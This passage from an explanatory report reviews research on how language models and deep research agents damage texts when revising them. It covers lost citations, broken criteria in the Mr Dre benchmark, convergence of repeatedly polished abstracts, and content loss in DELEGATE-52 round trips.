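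The advantage of this rule is that a high score on one goal cannot make up for failure on another. But a near miss gets the same mark as a complete failure, and a badly chosen threshold can exclude good work. The people who shortened passages for the same study kept about 80% of the words, so their typical rewrite would have failed. The printed threshold for change, at least 1.2 word edits for every word in the original, may be a misprint, because under the usual definition of edit distance a shortened text cannot have more than one edit per original word.

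RewriteLM still performed better than other models available at the time. Five language experts rated it 1.65 out of 2 for following instructions and 1.84 for preserving content. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1.48 and 1.78, and human writers scored 1.83 and 1.95.

Li, Nham and colleagues (2025), in *Dr Genré*, replaced the single mark with three rewards:

reward = *w*₁ × agreement + *w*₂ × coherence + *w*₃ × conciseness

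Agreement measures how well the rewrite follows the instruction, and coherence measures whether it is internally consistent. Conciseness means making few changes, however long the result is. The weights differ between tasks. For example, agreement has more weight for a detailed request to change an email than for a request for a new style.

Three methods of correcting facts in long answers show why the goals need separate scores. F1 combines how accurate an answer's facts are with how many of the expected facts it includes.

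| Method | F1 | Agreement | Coherence | Share of text edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace only the false claims | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 1.1% |
| Dr Genré, same weights for all tasks | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 5.8% |
| Dr Genré, weights for each task | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 2.7% |

Replacing only the false claims follows the instruction closely but often leaves the answer inconsistent. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer about the painter Bob Ross and his business partner Annette Kowalski. Once a correction gives her date of birth, a later sentence saying that their age difference is unknown has to change too. Task-specific weights halved the amount of editing but slightly reduced accuracy and coherence.

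On style tasks, Li and colleagues compared Dr Genré with a model trained on a pass-or-fail reward like RewriteLM's. Dr Genré followed instructions better (0.96 against 0.90) and wrote shorter rewrites (an average of 101 words against 181), but the other model had slightly higher entailment scores in both directions. Both used versions of PaLM 2, which is long superseded, and a language model judged how well the rewrites followed instructions and how coherent they were.

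### Which conflicts are unavoidable?

Two goals conflict only if no version of the text can satisfy both. *ConCISE* (2025) defines an answer as concise if removing any word would harm its meaning and accuracy. Until a text reaches that point, a reviser can shorten it without losing anything. Suppose a 300-word draft makes 30 claims, and clear prose needs at least eight words for each. A good reviser could reach 240 words with every claim intact. A limit of 200 words leaves room for only 25 claims, so even the most capable model must cut at least five. Whoever writes the instruction then needs to specify which claims matter most.

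Expansion is similarly limited, because a reviser can add supported facts only if it has the source. Even a necessary caveat adds words and takes some of the reader's attention. In the filter example, though, the caveat lowered the Flesch score by only two points once it had its own sentence.

Most of the other conflicts came from how the researchers defined or ordered the goals. RLDE's editor deleted text because, without the meaning penalty, deletion was rewarded. Separate passes for completeness and conciseness undid each other's changes because each addressed only one goal. Definitions of "concise" can also conflict. Deleting a redundant paragraph makes a text more concise by ConCISE's definition but less concise by Dr Genré's, because the deletion is a large edit.

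A safer objective sets a minimum for factual retention and improves readability only within that limit. In a weighted sum without such a minimum, a large enough gain in readability can always outweigh a lost claim. Retention has to be measured against the original draft, or small losses can build up, as they could in RLDE. The measure also has to detect missing caveats. Where the exact length does not matter, a range such as 230 to 260 words gives the reviser room to keep a caveat.

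## Revising long reports with citations

Someone revising a report with citations has to preserve both each claim and its link to its source. If the reviser deletes a citation or moves it beside a different claim, the original claim becomes harder to check, even if its wording is unchanged.

Many long reports with citations come from deep research agents, which plan a search, read web pages and write up an answer. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether five of these agents can revise their own reports. The agents were OpenAI Deep Research, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, LangChain's Open Deep Research, Tongyi Deep Research and DR Tulu. The researchers published their test suite, Mr Dre, in January and updated the paper in November.

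### How Mr Dre scores a report

The 266 questions come from three existing benchmarks. Each question has its own list of criteria, with averages of 13 to 26 per question in the three benchmarks. A criterion might require the report to explain a particular finding. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each criterion a score of 1 if the report meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not. Then:

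coverage = sum of (weight × score) for all criteria ÷ sum of the positive weights

A few criteria describe content that a report should avoid, such as misinformation. These have negative weights and lower the total.

To check the citations, a model lists the report's factual claims and the web address attached to each. Software fetches the pages, and the judge decides whether they support the claims. This gives two scores:

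citation faithfulness = supported claims ÷ claims with a citation

claim groundedness = supported claims ÷ all claims

OpenAI's first reports contained 64.0 claims on average, of which 29.3 had a citation and 20.6 had support from the cited page. By these averages, about 70% of cited claims were supported (faithfulness), as were about 32% of all claims (groundedness). A reviser could raise faithfulness to 100% by deleting the citations that didn't support their claims, an average of 8.7 per report, but groundedness would stay at 32%, so the scores need to be read together. A page that fails to load counts as no support, which may lower both scores somewhat, before and after revision.

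The presentation score uses ten yes-or-no questions about matters such as logical order, headings, transitions and consistent terms:

presentation = questions passed ÷ questions that apply to the report

The last measure compares two versions of a report:

break rate = covered criteria whose score got worse ÷ all criteria the earlier version covered

A partly met criterion counts as covered, and a drop in score from 1 to 0.5 counts as a break. For unwanted content the test is reversed, so adding more of it counts as a break. Unlike factual retention, the break rate excludes claims that aren't relevant to any criterion, so a revision can lose correct statements without affecting the break rate.

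An inconsistent judge would mark criteria as broken even if the report had not changed. To test for this, two members of the team checked 30 criteria that the judge had marked as broken. They agreed with 95.8% of its scores for the two versions, so most of the breaks appear to be real.

### Requests for reflection, content and format

Each agent wrote a report and then revised it under three separate conditions:

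- **Reflection:** the agent had to review and improve its report without being told what was wrong.
- **Content:** a simulated user asked for one missing item, such as evidence that a small, high-quality dataset can match a much larger one.
- **Format:** a simulated user asked for a change of presentation, such as a glossary, bold type for key terms or more varied sentences.

The format requests most resemble a fluency pass. The researchers wrote 21 of them, and a model adapted them to each report. Two people checked 50 of the adapted requests and found that none required changing existing content. Coverage still fell for all five agents, and about 21% of previously covered criteria got worse.

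One format request asked only for a better mix of short and long sentences in a report on the software company Palantir. The draft said that the company went public through a direct listing in September 2020, but also loosely called this an IPO. The revised passage kept only "IPO", which is the wrong term. It also dropped a paragraph about early revenue from government contracts and added a claim, absent from the original passage, that Palantir's software linked "financial records, and travel logs".

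Content requests did more damage, with an average break rate of 31%, even though the agents usually made the requested change more than 90% of the time. Fixing one item cannot make up for losses on that scale. If a report covers seven of its 14 criteria, a successful revision adds one, but a 31% break rate weakens about two of the original seven. Actual net losses were smaller than this suggests, presumably because many breaks were partial and some rewrites happened to cover other missing items.

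Break rates were lowest under reflection. Chen and colleagues suggest that a specific request leads an agent to edit more aggressively. But break rates also fell when a content request named several missing items instead of one, so specificity alone can't explain the difference. Users are therefore better off sending several requests together.

LangChain's agent was the clear exception to the loss of coverage under reflection, because its coverage rose. But its reports grew by an average of 10.6 claims, while the number of claims supported by their citations grew by only 1.7, so both citation scores fell.

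The fall in coverage after format requests was statistically significant for all five agents (p = 0.002 or lower). After content requests, it was significant for every agent except DR Tulu. After reflection, it was significant only for OpenAI and Sonar, so the evidence that reflection reduces coverage is much weaker. The paper also reports that break rates were significantly above zero, but this means little because a break rate cannot be negative.

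Over three rounds of content requests, the agents also undid earlier fixes. Sonar had satisfied 90% of requests after its first revision, but after its third, only 66% of all the earlier requests were still satisfied, even though they were still in its prompt.

### Little presentation to gain

On a core set of 75 questions, the first reports from OpenAI and DR Tulu scored 97.0 and 97.7 out of 100 for presentation, which left almost no room for improvement. After the format requests, these scores fell slightly, by 0.3 and 0.9 points. The agents did what the user asked in at least 94% of cases, but reports earn no direct credit on the ten scoring questions for adding a glossary or a summary box. OpenAI's citation faithfulness also fell, by 19.9 points.

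Sonar had more to gain because its reports were about twice as long as the others' and often used dense prose where a list or table would have been easier to scan. Reflection raised its presentation score by 2.5 to 6.0 points, depending on the benchmark, but lowered its citation faithfulness by 55.6 to 67.4 points and left 68% of its reports with no citations.

A rewrite could still help readers in ways the ten questions don't measure. But a developer who uses a checklist like this to decide whether to polish a report has little reason to rewrite a draft that already scores 97.

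### How citations disappear

Tongyi's agent is not trained to cite sources, so the citation results cover the other four agents. The table shows how many claims per report the cited pages supported, on average.

| Agent | First report | After reflection | After content request | After format request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.6 | 16.1 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Sonar | 96.4 | 9.4 | 67.0 | 42.4 |
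| LangChain | 27.3 | 29.0 | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| DR Tulu | 43.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 44.8 |

After a content request, reports by OpenAI's agent had 6.3 fewer claims with a citation and 9.2 fewer with support. Lost citations can't explain the whole drop in support, so some claims must have kept a citation but lost their support, or the agent must have added new claims with citations that did not support them.

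Sonar's main fault was leaving citations out. Faithfulness is undefined for a report with no cited claims, because the calculation divides by zero. Sonar's average counts imply that faithfulness fell from about 77% to 38% under reflection. The published fall is much larger, so the researchers apparently scored reports without citations as zero. Much of that fall would then come from missing citations rather than false ones. Sonar also left citations out after format requests, but less often, in 21% of reports.

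DR Tulu's citation counts barely changed, which shows that an agent can revise a report without heavy citation loss. Chen and colleagues do not establish why it did better.

In one example from the paper, the first version of a report on the AI company DeepSeek cited 34 numbered sources throughout the text. The user asked for more about one model's creative abilities and its use in specialised fields. The revised report listed 20 sources at the end, but the passage shown contains no citation markers, so a reader cannot tell which source supports which statement.

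*ReadingMachine* (2026), which describes a system for summarising large collections of papers, reports a similar loss. The system lost about a third of the citations as it repeatedly merged findings into its summaries. The developers believe that most of the findings remained without their citations. They also noticed that the model tended to give no more than four citations for a point, even when instructed to include more. A reviser with this tendency would trim long strings of citations.

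### A separate reviser

Deep research agents are built to search and reason over many steps, and may be poor at small edits. Chen and colleagues therefore used a different model for the revision, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a small open model from 2025 that follows instructions well. It received the question, the report and the user's request, and could make up to ten web searches. They prompted it to address the request locally and leave other parts unchanged, but did not mention citations. The model then returned the whole report.

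The researchers tested this reviser on reports by OpenAI and DR Tulu, using the core set. The table shows the change in points from the first report, followed by the break rate.

| Report and request | Who revised | Coverage | Faithfulness | Groundedness | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content | Original agent | −3.7 | −22.2 | −13.9 | 29.6% |
| | Separate reviser | +5.1 | −30.4 | −9.4 | 10.7% |
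| OpenAI, format | Original agent | −4.5 | −19.9 | −12.6 | 19.1% |
| | Separate reviser | −3.1 | −16.3 | −11.9 | 16.8% |
| DR Tulu, content | Original agent | +0.6 | −4.1 | −4.0 | 25.6% |
| | Separate reviser | +5.8 | −8.4 | −11.3 | 9.5% |
| DR Tulu, format | Original agent | −0.9 | −1.8 | +1.5 | 13.1% |
| | Separate reviser | −0.3 | −1.4 | −20.1 | 12.6% |

With content requests, the separate reviser cut the break rate by almost two thirds and turned OpenAI's loss of coverage into a gain, but it made little difference with format requests. This is discouraging for fluency passes, because a request for better style gives even a careful editor a reason to edit the whole text, while a missing item usually belongs in one place.

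The reviser did not solve the citation problem either. After content requests, the faithfulness of OpenAI's reports fell from 74.6 to 44.2, a larger drop than when the original agent revised them. The share of claims with a citation, roughly estimated by dividing groundedness by faithfulness, seems to have risen from about 51% to 64%, but many of the citations did not support the claims. After format requests, the estimated share in DR Tulu's reports fell from about 77% to 49%, while the remaining citations were nearly as reliable as before. A check for missing citations would have caught the damage to DR Tulu's reports but not to OpenAI's.

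The researchers also tried having GPT-4.1 turn the user's request into a list of insertions, deletions and changes. Each entry gave the section and quoted a few words to mark the place. The original agent then received the list and an instruction to change nothing else. With content requests, this cut OpenAI's break rate to 16.1% and DR Tulu's to 14.1%. DR Tulu's coverage and both citation scores rose slightly, the only combination in which all three improved. But OpenAI's faithfulness fell by 26.3 points with content requests and 31.7 with format requests. The agent still had to write out the full report, so it could change passages that weren't on the list.

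### Stronger models and later tests

The OpenAI agent in the main experiment ran on o4-mini-deep-research. Chen and colleagues also tried the stronger o3-deep-research, but could afford only ten questions because each report cost an estimated $5 to $8. Its coverage fell by 11.3 points after content requests and 2.4 after format requests, and rose by 0.5 under reflection. Its break rates were 19.1%, 8.4% and 4.6% respectively. Citation faithfulness fell in all three conditions, including by 21.7 points under reflection. Ten questions are too few for precise estimates, but the stronger model clearly still damaged its reports. OpenAI shut down both models in its API on 23 July 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, so nobody can extend the experiment there.

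Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues ran a similar test in June 2026 (*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*), using LangChain's system and three models, the newest being DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They gave the agents 50 tasks with a total of 1,998 criteria. In one condition, the agents reflected on their first reports without guidance. In another, GPT-4.1 examined the judge's results and described gaps in the research, such as relying on summaries where official filings were needed.

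| Model | Reflection: criteria gained / lost | Guidance: criteria gained / lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 174 / 112 | 393 / 126 |
| GPT-4.1 | 158 / 145 | 374 / 166 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 199 / 198 | 301 / 166 |

Guidance roughly doubled the gains for the GPT models but did not reduce their losses. GPT-4.1-mini gained the most from reflection, which fits the exception in Mr Dre, where LangChain's system used the same model.

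These reports also had more room to improve on presentation, with scores between 46 and 60 out of 100, but reflection still lowered the score for all three models by 1.3 to 4.9 points. High starting scores therefore don't fully explain why revision failed to improve presentation in Mr Dre. LangChain's system repeats its research and writes a new report at every turn, so a revision can lose good structure as easily as it can lose facts.

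Reusing more of the old report seems to help a model keep the criteria it had already met. In a further revision, GPT-4.1 kept 27% of the web addresses it had cited and under 2% of the five-word sequences, and lost 23.6% of the criteria it had met. DeepSeek kept 54% of the addresses and 27% of the sequences, and lost 9.0% of the criteria. GPT-4.1-mini fell between them on all three measures. Three models are too few to prove the connection, but one would expect it, because a model that starts again has to find and state every correct point a second time.

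Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for the stage where citation errors arise. In August they examined three leading open research systems, in which some agents search and take notes while an orchestrator assembles and edits the final report. Citation recall, the share of statements needing a citation that had a supporting one, was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

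When each faulty sentence was traced back to its origin, the orchestrator accounted for 84.7% of AI-Q's errors, 52.6% of MS-Agent's and all of TrajectoryKit's. In AI-Q, about 70% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations and the rest were unsupported claims. MS-Agent sometimes cited the numbers of its own internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. TrajectoryKit, which used a much smaller model, mostly erred by attaching invented statistics to real sources. The method does not separate the orchestrator's first assembly of the report from its later edits, so some of these errors may predate any revision.

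One added sentence in AI-Q's prompt, forbidding the orchestrator to use information without citations, raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.6% on a larger set of 50 questions. Replacing the researchers' notes with excerpts from the original pages instead raised it to 69.7%. Neither change noticeably affected the overall quality score. The standard errors were between three and four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the instruction takes almost no effort to add.

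### Editing the report in place

A system can also limit the damage by storing the report in parts. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (Chen and Bao, 2026) presents such a system for reports that need regular updates. It stores the outline, sections and evidence separately, and the evidence includes each source's address and full text. When an update is due, software fetches the sources again and compares them with the stored copies. If less than 90% of the text matches, a model works out which claims have changed. The agent then leaves each section alone, revises it or extends it.

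Chen and Bao simulated yearly updates from 2016 to 2025 by restricting which web pages the agents could find. With Qwen3.5 models, reports scored 49.1 for quality after a single update, compared with 48.8 for reports written from scratch. Reports that went through the whole chain of updates averaged 49.2. The updating system used up to 33% fewer tokens and 61% fewer searches, and its reports shared far more wording with the previous year's. This overlap is unsurprising because the system writing from scratch never saw the earlier report. Chen and Bao did not measure broken criteria or citation faithfulness, so their results show that updating in place can maintain overall quality, but not that it preserves every citation.

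*PatchWrite* (2026) applies the idea to single lines of AI-drafted scientific papers. An edit can change only a marked range of lines, and the system accepts it only if the document still compiles and passes an evidence check. Readers compared 16 pairs of documents in which the facts had to stay fixed, and they always preferred the version with the limited edit to the one with a rewritten section, although both had repaired the original fault. The main stress test used ideal edits prepared in advance, so it shows that the system protects surrounding text but doesn't show whether a model will propose good edits.

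*ReadingMachine* includes a simpler safeguard for systems that must rewrite whole sections. It compares the citations in each finished summary with those attached to the underlying findings, then gives a model the relevant findings and asks it to insert any missing citations. This would catch a report that had lost all its citations, as most of Sonar's did under reflection, but not a citation attached to the wrong claim.

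## Repeated passes: when text settles and when damage builds up

A writing system can feed a revised text back to its reviser any number of times. If each pass changes less than the one before, the text settles, and extra passes cost money but do little further harm. If each pass adds new errors, the damage builds up. Two 2026 studies seem to point in opposite directions. In one, GPT-5.5 soon stopped changing short abstracts. In the other, 19 models damaged work documents a little more with almost every round of editing.

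A fixed point is a text y that the reviser returns unchanged, so that R(y) = y. In theory, if the reviser always gives the same output for the same input and its output has a maximum length, repeated passes must eventually reach a fixed point or a repeating cycle of texts. This is because only a finite number of texts are possible, so the reviser must at some point return one that it has returned before. But this could take a very long time, and the result may have little in common with the draft.

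### Fifty abstracts, ten passes each

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, took 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and had GPT-5.5 revise each one ten times. In each pass the model received the paper's title, the current version of the abstract and the same instruction. The researchers then measured how much the pass had changed:

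Δₜ = edit distance(yₜ, yₜ₊₁) ÷ max(|yₜ|, |yₜ₊₁|, 1)

This is the normalised edit distance from the library example, but it counts characters instead of words, and |y| is the length of a version in characters. If a pass changes "may improve" to "improves" in a 1,250-character abstract, it deletes four characters, including the space, and inserts one, so Δ is 5 ÷ 1,250, or 0.4%.

The edits shrank quickly. At the model's default temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens, this curve fits the averages closely:

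Δₜ ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The first pass has t = 0, which gives 0.0585 + 0.0070 = 0.0655. For the second pass, e^(−0.923) is about 0.397, which gives 0.0232 + 0.0070 = 0.0302.

| Pass | t | Share of characters changed, from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.55% |
| 2 | 1 | 3.02% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.62% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.07% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.85% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.70% |

The first part of the formula shrinks by about 60% with every pass, while the second part stays at 0.7%. By this formula, the first three passes account for about two thirds of the total editing over ten passes. The 0.7% may not be a true lower limit, since the measured tenth edit averaged only 0.55%. At temperature 0, where the model should always take the most likely token, the first edit averaged 5.9% and the tenth 0.03%.

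Wu and colleagues propose stopping when a text has settled, which they define as two passes in a row that each change less than 2% of the characters and alter the word count by less than 3%. The third and fourth passes are the first pair on the curve with edits below 2%, so a typical run at the default temperature would stop after four passes. All 50 abstracts met the rule within ten passes at both temperatures.

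Waiting for a pass to return an exact copy would work less well. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts came through at least one pass unchanged, but only 56% were unchanged in the tenth. At temperature 0, every abstract had at least one unchanged pass, yet four of the 50 changed again in the last one. If the same input always produced the same output, an abstract that came through one pass unchanged would never change again, so GPT-5.5 was not fully repeatable at temperature 0.

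Like any limit on edit size, the rule can miss a changed claim. Losing "may" in the example above changes only 0.4% of the characters, and the 2% limit allows up to 24 character edits per pass in an abstract of that length.

### Were the settled abstracts better?

A judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared three versions of each of ten abstracts from the temperature 0 runs. It scored them from 1 to 5 and chose the tenth rewrite as the best every time.

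| | Original | After 1 pass | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness | 3.9 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Scientific style | 3.5 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Technical fidelity | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Unnecessary change (lower is better) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The first pass made by far the largest average edit, but the conciseness score rose by only 0.3 points after it and by another 0.8 over the nine smaller edits that followed. The later edits may have been unusually well chosen. The paper doesn't mention hiding or shuffling the order of the versions, so the judge may also have favoured whichever one it took to be final.

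The perfect fidelity scores are weak evidence that the facts survived, because no person checked them and LLM judges can miss altered claims, as Kaliutau found. The abstracts changed much less than Kaliutau's passages, which should have made the judge's task easier. But a text can settle after losing a claim. If the first pass drops a qualifier, the reviser works from text without it in later passes and may leave the faulty sentence unchanged.

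The prompt also made the text more likely to settle. It included instructions to GPT-5.5 to keep a sentence unchanged if it was already optimal, to avoid needless synonyms, and to add or remove no important information. An instruction such as "make this more engaging" would favor changes on every pass. The abstracts were also short, and researchers had already polished them for publication. In a smaller test at temperature 0, 15 abstracts from ICML 2020 also settled, although their first edit was larger, at 7.6%. These abstracts predate ChatGPT, so the result does not depend on a language model having already edited the text.

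### Round trips in DELEGATE-52

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested much heavier editing. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. Each set comes with five to ten editing tasks.

Scoring an edited document normally requires a correct answer to compare it with. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing every edit with one that reverses it. In one example, the model splits a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense. The same model then merges the files back into one list in date order, in a new conversation with no record of the first step. A perfect model would recover the original accounts. This pair of edits is a round trip and counts as two interactions.

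The main experiment chained ten round trips, each starting from the previous one's output. After each round trip, software written for that field compared the document with the original. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each make up 40% of the score, and tips the other 20%. Writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g does.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
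|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten, so a short test can be a poor guide to performance on a long job. Losses also varied greatly by field. With Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved essentially everything, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

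A model would often complete several round trips almost perfectly and then lose 10 points or more in a single one, so most runs did not show the steady erosion that the averages suggest. These large failures caused at least 80% of the total loss for every model. At least one occurred in 55% of GPT 5.4's runs and 38% of Gemini's. A rule that stops after two quiet passes would offer little protection, because a large failure can still follow two clean round trips.

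The type of damage also varied between models. Missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22% to 27% for the two Claude 4.6 models. The rest was content that was still there but wrong. A check on document length would catch a lot of the missing content but very little of the wrong content.

All these models now have successors, and the published scores stop at GPT 5.4, from March 2026. Newer models may well do better, since OpenAI's best score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. *DocOps* (July 2026), a different benchmark, had agents edit files in their original formats. These agents also did substantially worse on tasks that required tracking many steps or preserving a document's structure.

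### Why the loss slows down

GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the content in its first round trip. If it had kept the same share each time, its score after ten round trips would have been 55.6% (0.943¹⁰). The actual score was 71.5%, and the last round trip lowered it by only 0.6 points.

The 16-point gap shows that the average loss per round trip fell, but not that the documents had stabilized. It also doesn't show that the model became more careful, because each interaction was a new conversation in which the model had no memory of earlier mistakes.

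Averaging can produce part of the gap even if each document's rate of loss stays constant. Suppose half the documents lose nothing and the other half lose 11.4% in every round trip. The average score after the first round trip is 94.3%. After ten, the second half is down to 29.8% and the overall average is 64.9%, above the 55.6% that would remain if every document lost 5.7% each time. The difference between Python files and most other documents suggests that something like this happened.

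Repetition is another cause. Most sets had fewer than ten tasks, so some tasks were repeated. Laban and colleagues tested the effect of this separately on one set of documents from each of 50 fields, with a model repeating a single task and its reverse ten times. GPT 5.4 kept 87.1% of the content (the paper's text gives 88.5%), compared with 66.9% when the tasks varied. The first round trip removed about as much content in both conditions, so nearly all the difference arose in later rounds. A model that repeats one task seems to turn the document into a form it can handle with few new errors, much as GPT-5.5 did with the abstracts.

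Earlier damage can also limit later damage, since a model can't remove an ingredient that is already missing. Some later tasks became impossible because the content they referred to was gone.

When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT 5.4's score kept falling, but more slowly, from 72.9% after 20 interactions to 62.9% after 60 and 58.7% after 100. A constant loss at the first-round rate would have left about 5%, so extrapolating from the first round greatly overstates the damage in long chains. But there was no sign that further editing eventually became harmless.

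### Tools and the later clarification

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models simple tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by an average of six points after 20 interactions, even though a model that can run code or replace a single line doesn't need to write out the whole file again. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%, and GPT 4.1 from 49.5% to 40.4%.

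Even with the tools, the models often wrote out the new file by hand, as they had before. GPT 5.4 did so in 49% of cases and relied on code alone in 45%, while GPT 4.1 relied on code alone in only 10%. Using the tools also took two to five times as many input tokens. The researchers had left out tasks that a simple script could finish, such as sorting a spreadsheet. The result is therefore weak evidence about editors that restrict a model to small patches.

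In response to discussion of the paper, the same three researchers published a clarification in May, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026). They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and warn against treating their simple tools as representative of commercial systems. They put the loss for strong models at 19% to 34% overall, which matches the range of the five best scores, and at under 1% for Python. They also say that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checks between steps and tools made for a particular field. That is plausible, but the clarification includes no measurements of such systems.

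The round-trip method doesn't show which of the two steps caused an error. Its scores may also slightly overstate what the models can do, because a partly completed task may be easier to reverse, and an LLM judge classified about one in six steps as partial attempts.

### Chains of rephrasing and translation

Experiments on rephrasing come closer to a repeated fluency pass. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran chains of 100 rounds with three small models, all since superseded (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B). In most chains, the models translated short English texts into another language and back. In others, they rephrased news articles with an instruction to preserve the full meaning.

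In the rephrasing chains, similarity to the original wording fell quickly. Factual accuracy fell more steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. Chains that mixed models lost more than chains that used a single model. Accuracy was measured with FActScore, the share of claims in the new version that the original supports, which does not measure omissions.

One translation chain between English and Thai started with a news report about a lorry driver whom a court had fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation after a rock struck it and caused an explosion. The hundredth version told nearly the same story about a small car. The figure 50,000 remained through all 100 rounds while almost everything around it changed, so a check for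 lost numerals alone would have passed every version. The text changed far less in the last 50 rounds than in the first 50, which shows that a text can become fairly stable long after it has become inaccurate.

Thai was an extreme case, with accuracy falling over four times as fast as through French in tests with Llama and news articles. The settings also had a large effect. In a French chain at a temperature close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, but at temperature 1 it kept falling. Stricter prompts also reduced the loss. The low-temperature result suggests that distortion can stop early, at least for translation between similar languages, although Mohamed and colleagues call it unavoidable.

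*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar mixture. Some chains settled early, while others alternated between nearly identical versions or, when the model picked tokens at random, kept drifting. Alternation is another reason to stop when a pass makes only a small edit, rather than wait for an exact copy, because a text that switches between "shows that" and "shows" never comes back unchanged.

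Hedges may be especially likely to disappear over repeated passes. Belem and colleagues had models rewrite texts five times in a row, and the certainty of the claims rose further across all their tasks and models. For example, if each pass dropped 10% of the remaining hedges and restored none, 59% (0.9⁵) would be left after five passes.

Whether a chain appears stable also depends on what researchers measure. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased medical notes five times, and other models then used the results to predict whether a patient would return to hospital and to assign the standard codes for each diagnosis. The predictions stayed about as good as before, but the coding became progressively less accurate, sometimes by a large margin, because repeated rephrasing removed the fine clinical details that the codes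 depend on.

### Why the two results differ

The abstracts and the DELEGATE-52 documents went through very different treatment:

| | Abstract refinement | DELEGATE-52 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Polish the text | Transform the document, then reverse the change |
| Instructions | The same every time | Five to ten tasks in rotation |
| Length | One abstract, at most 700 tokens after each pass | 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, plus 8,000 to 12,000 of unrelated material |
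| Main measure | Characters changed since the previous version | Content recovered from the original |

The size of the edits is probably the most important difference. GPT-5.5 changed about 6% of an abstract in the first pass and less in each later pass. A DELEGATE-52 task can require the model to move, sort or convert every entry in a document and then undo the change. Splitting and merging documents or classifying their contents did more damage on average than local changes to the text. The benchmark excludes open-ended requests such as "improve the writing style" because they have no exact reverse, so its 25% loss is not an estimate of what ten fluency passes would do to a report.

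Damage keeps building up when the instructions change between passes. Repeating one instruction lets the text settle into a form that satisfies that instruction, which a different one then disturbs. The deep research agents that undid earlier fixes also received a new request in each round. But changing instructions can't explain all the damage, because GPT 5.4 still lost about 13% of the content when it repeated one task.

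Longer documents suffer more damage. In a test on five fields without the unrelated material, GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens after 20 interactions, but 59.9% in documents of about 10,000 tokens. After the first round trip, the gap was seven points. Removing the unrelated material from the main experiment raised the model's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

The two studies also use different baselines. The edit distance in the abstract study, like RLDE's length penalty, compares each version only with the previous one, so small changes can add up unnoticed. DELEGATE-52 compares every version with the original, so an early loss still counts even if nothing changes afterwards.

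The only direct evidence on content in the abstract study comes from the Gemini judge, and Laban and colleagues found that LLM judges are poor at this task. They compared GPT 5.4's ratings of edited documents with the scores from their own software. The rank correlation was 0.63 overall, but only 0.47 for documents within 20% of their original length. LLM judges also tended to overrate damaged documents that looked much like the originals, as a lightly polished abstract does.

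A system that repeats one cautious fluency pass on a short text should therefore behave more like the abstract study, and can usually stop after two to four passes. A system that shortens a long report, reorganises it, changes its tone and then expands it again is more like DELEGATE-52, even if every step is called polishing.

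## Why a reviser often fails to correct errors

Detecting that a claim is wrong and finding the right replacement are separate abilities, and a reviser needs both to correct an error. In the invented draft that gives 1923 as the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, one reviser might miss the error. Another might flag the year and change it to 1930, which is also wrong.

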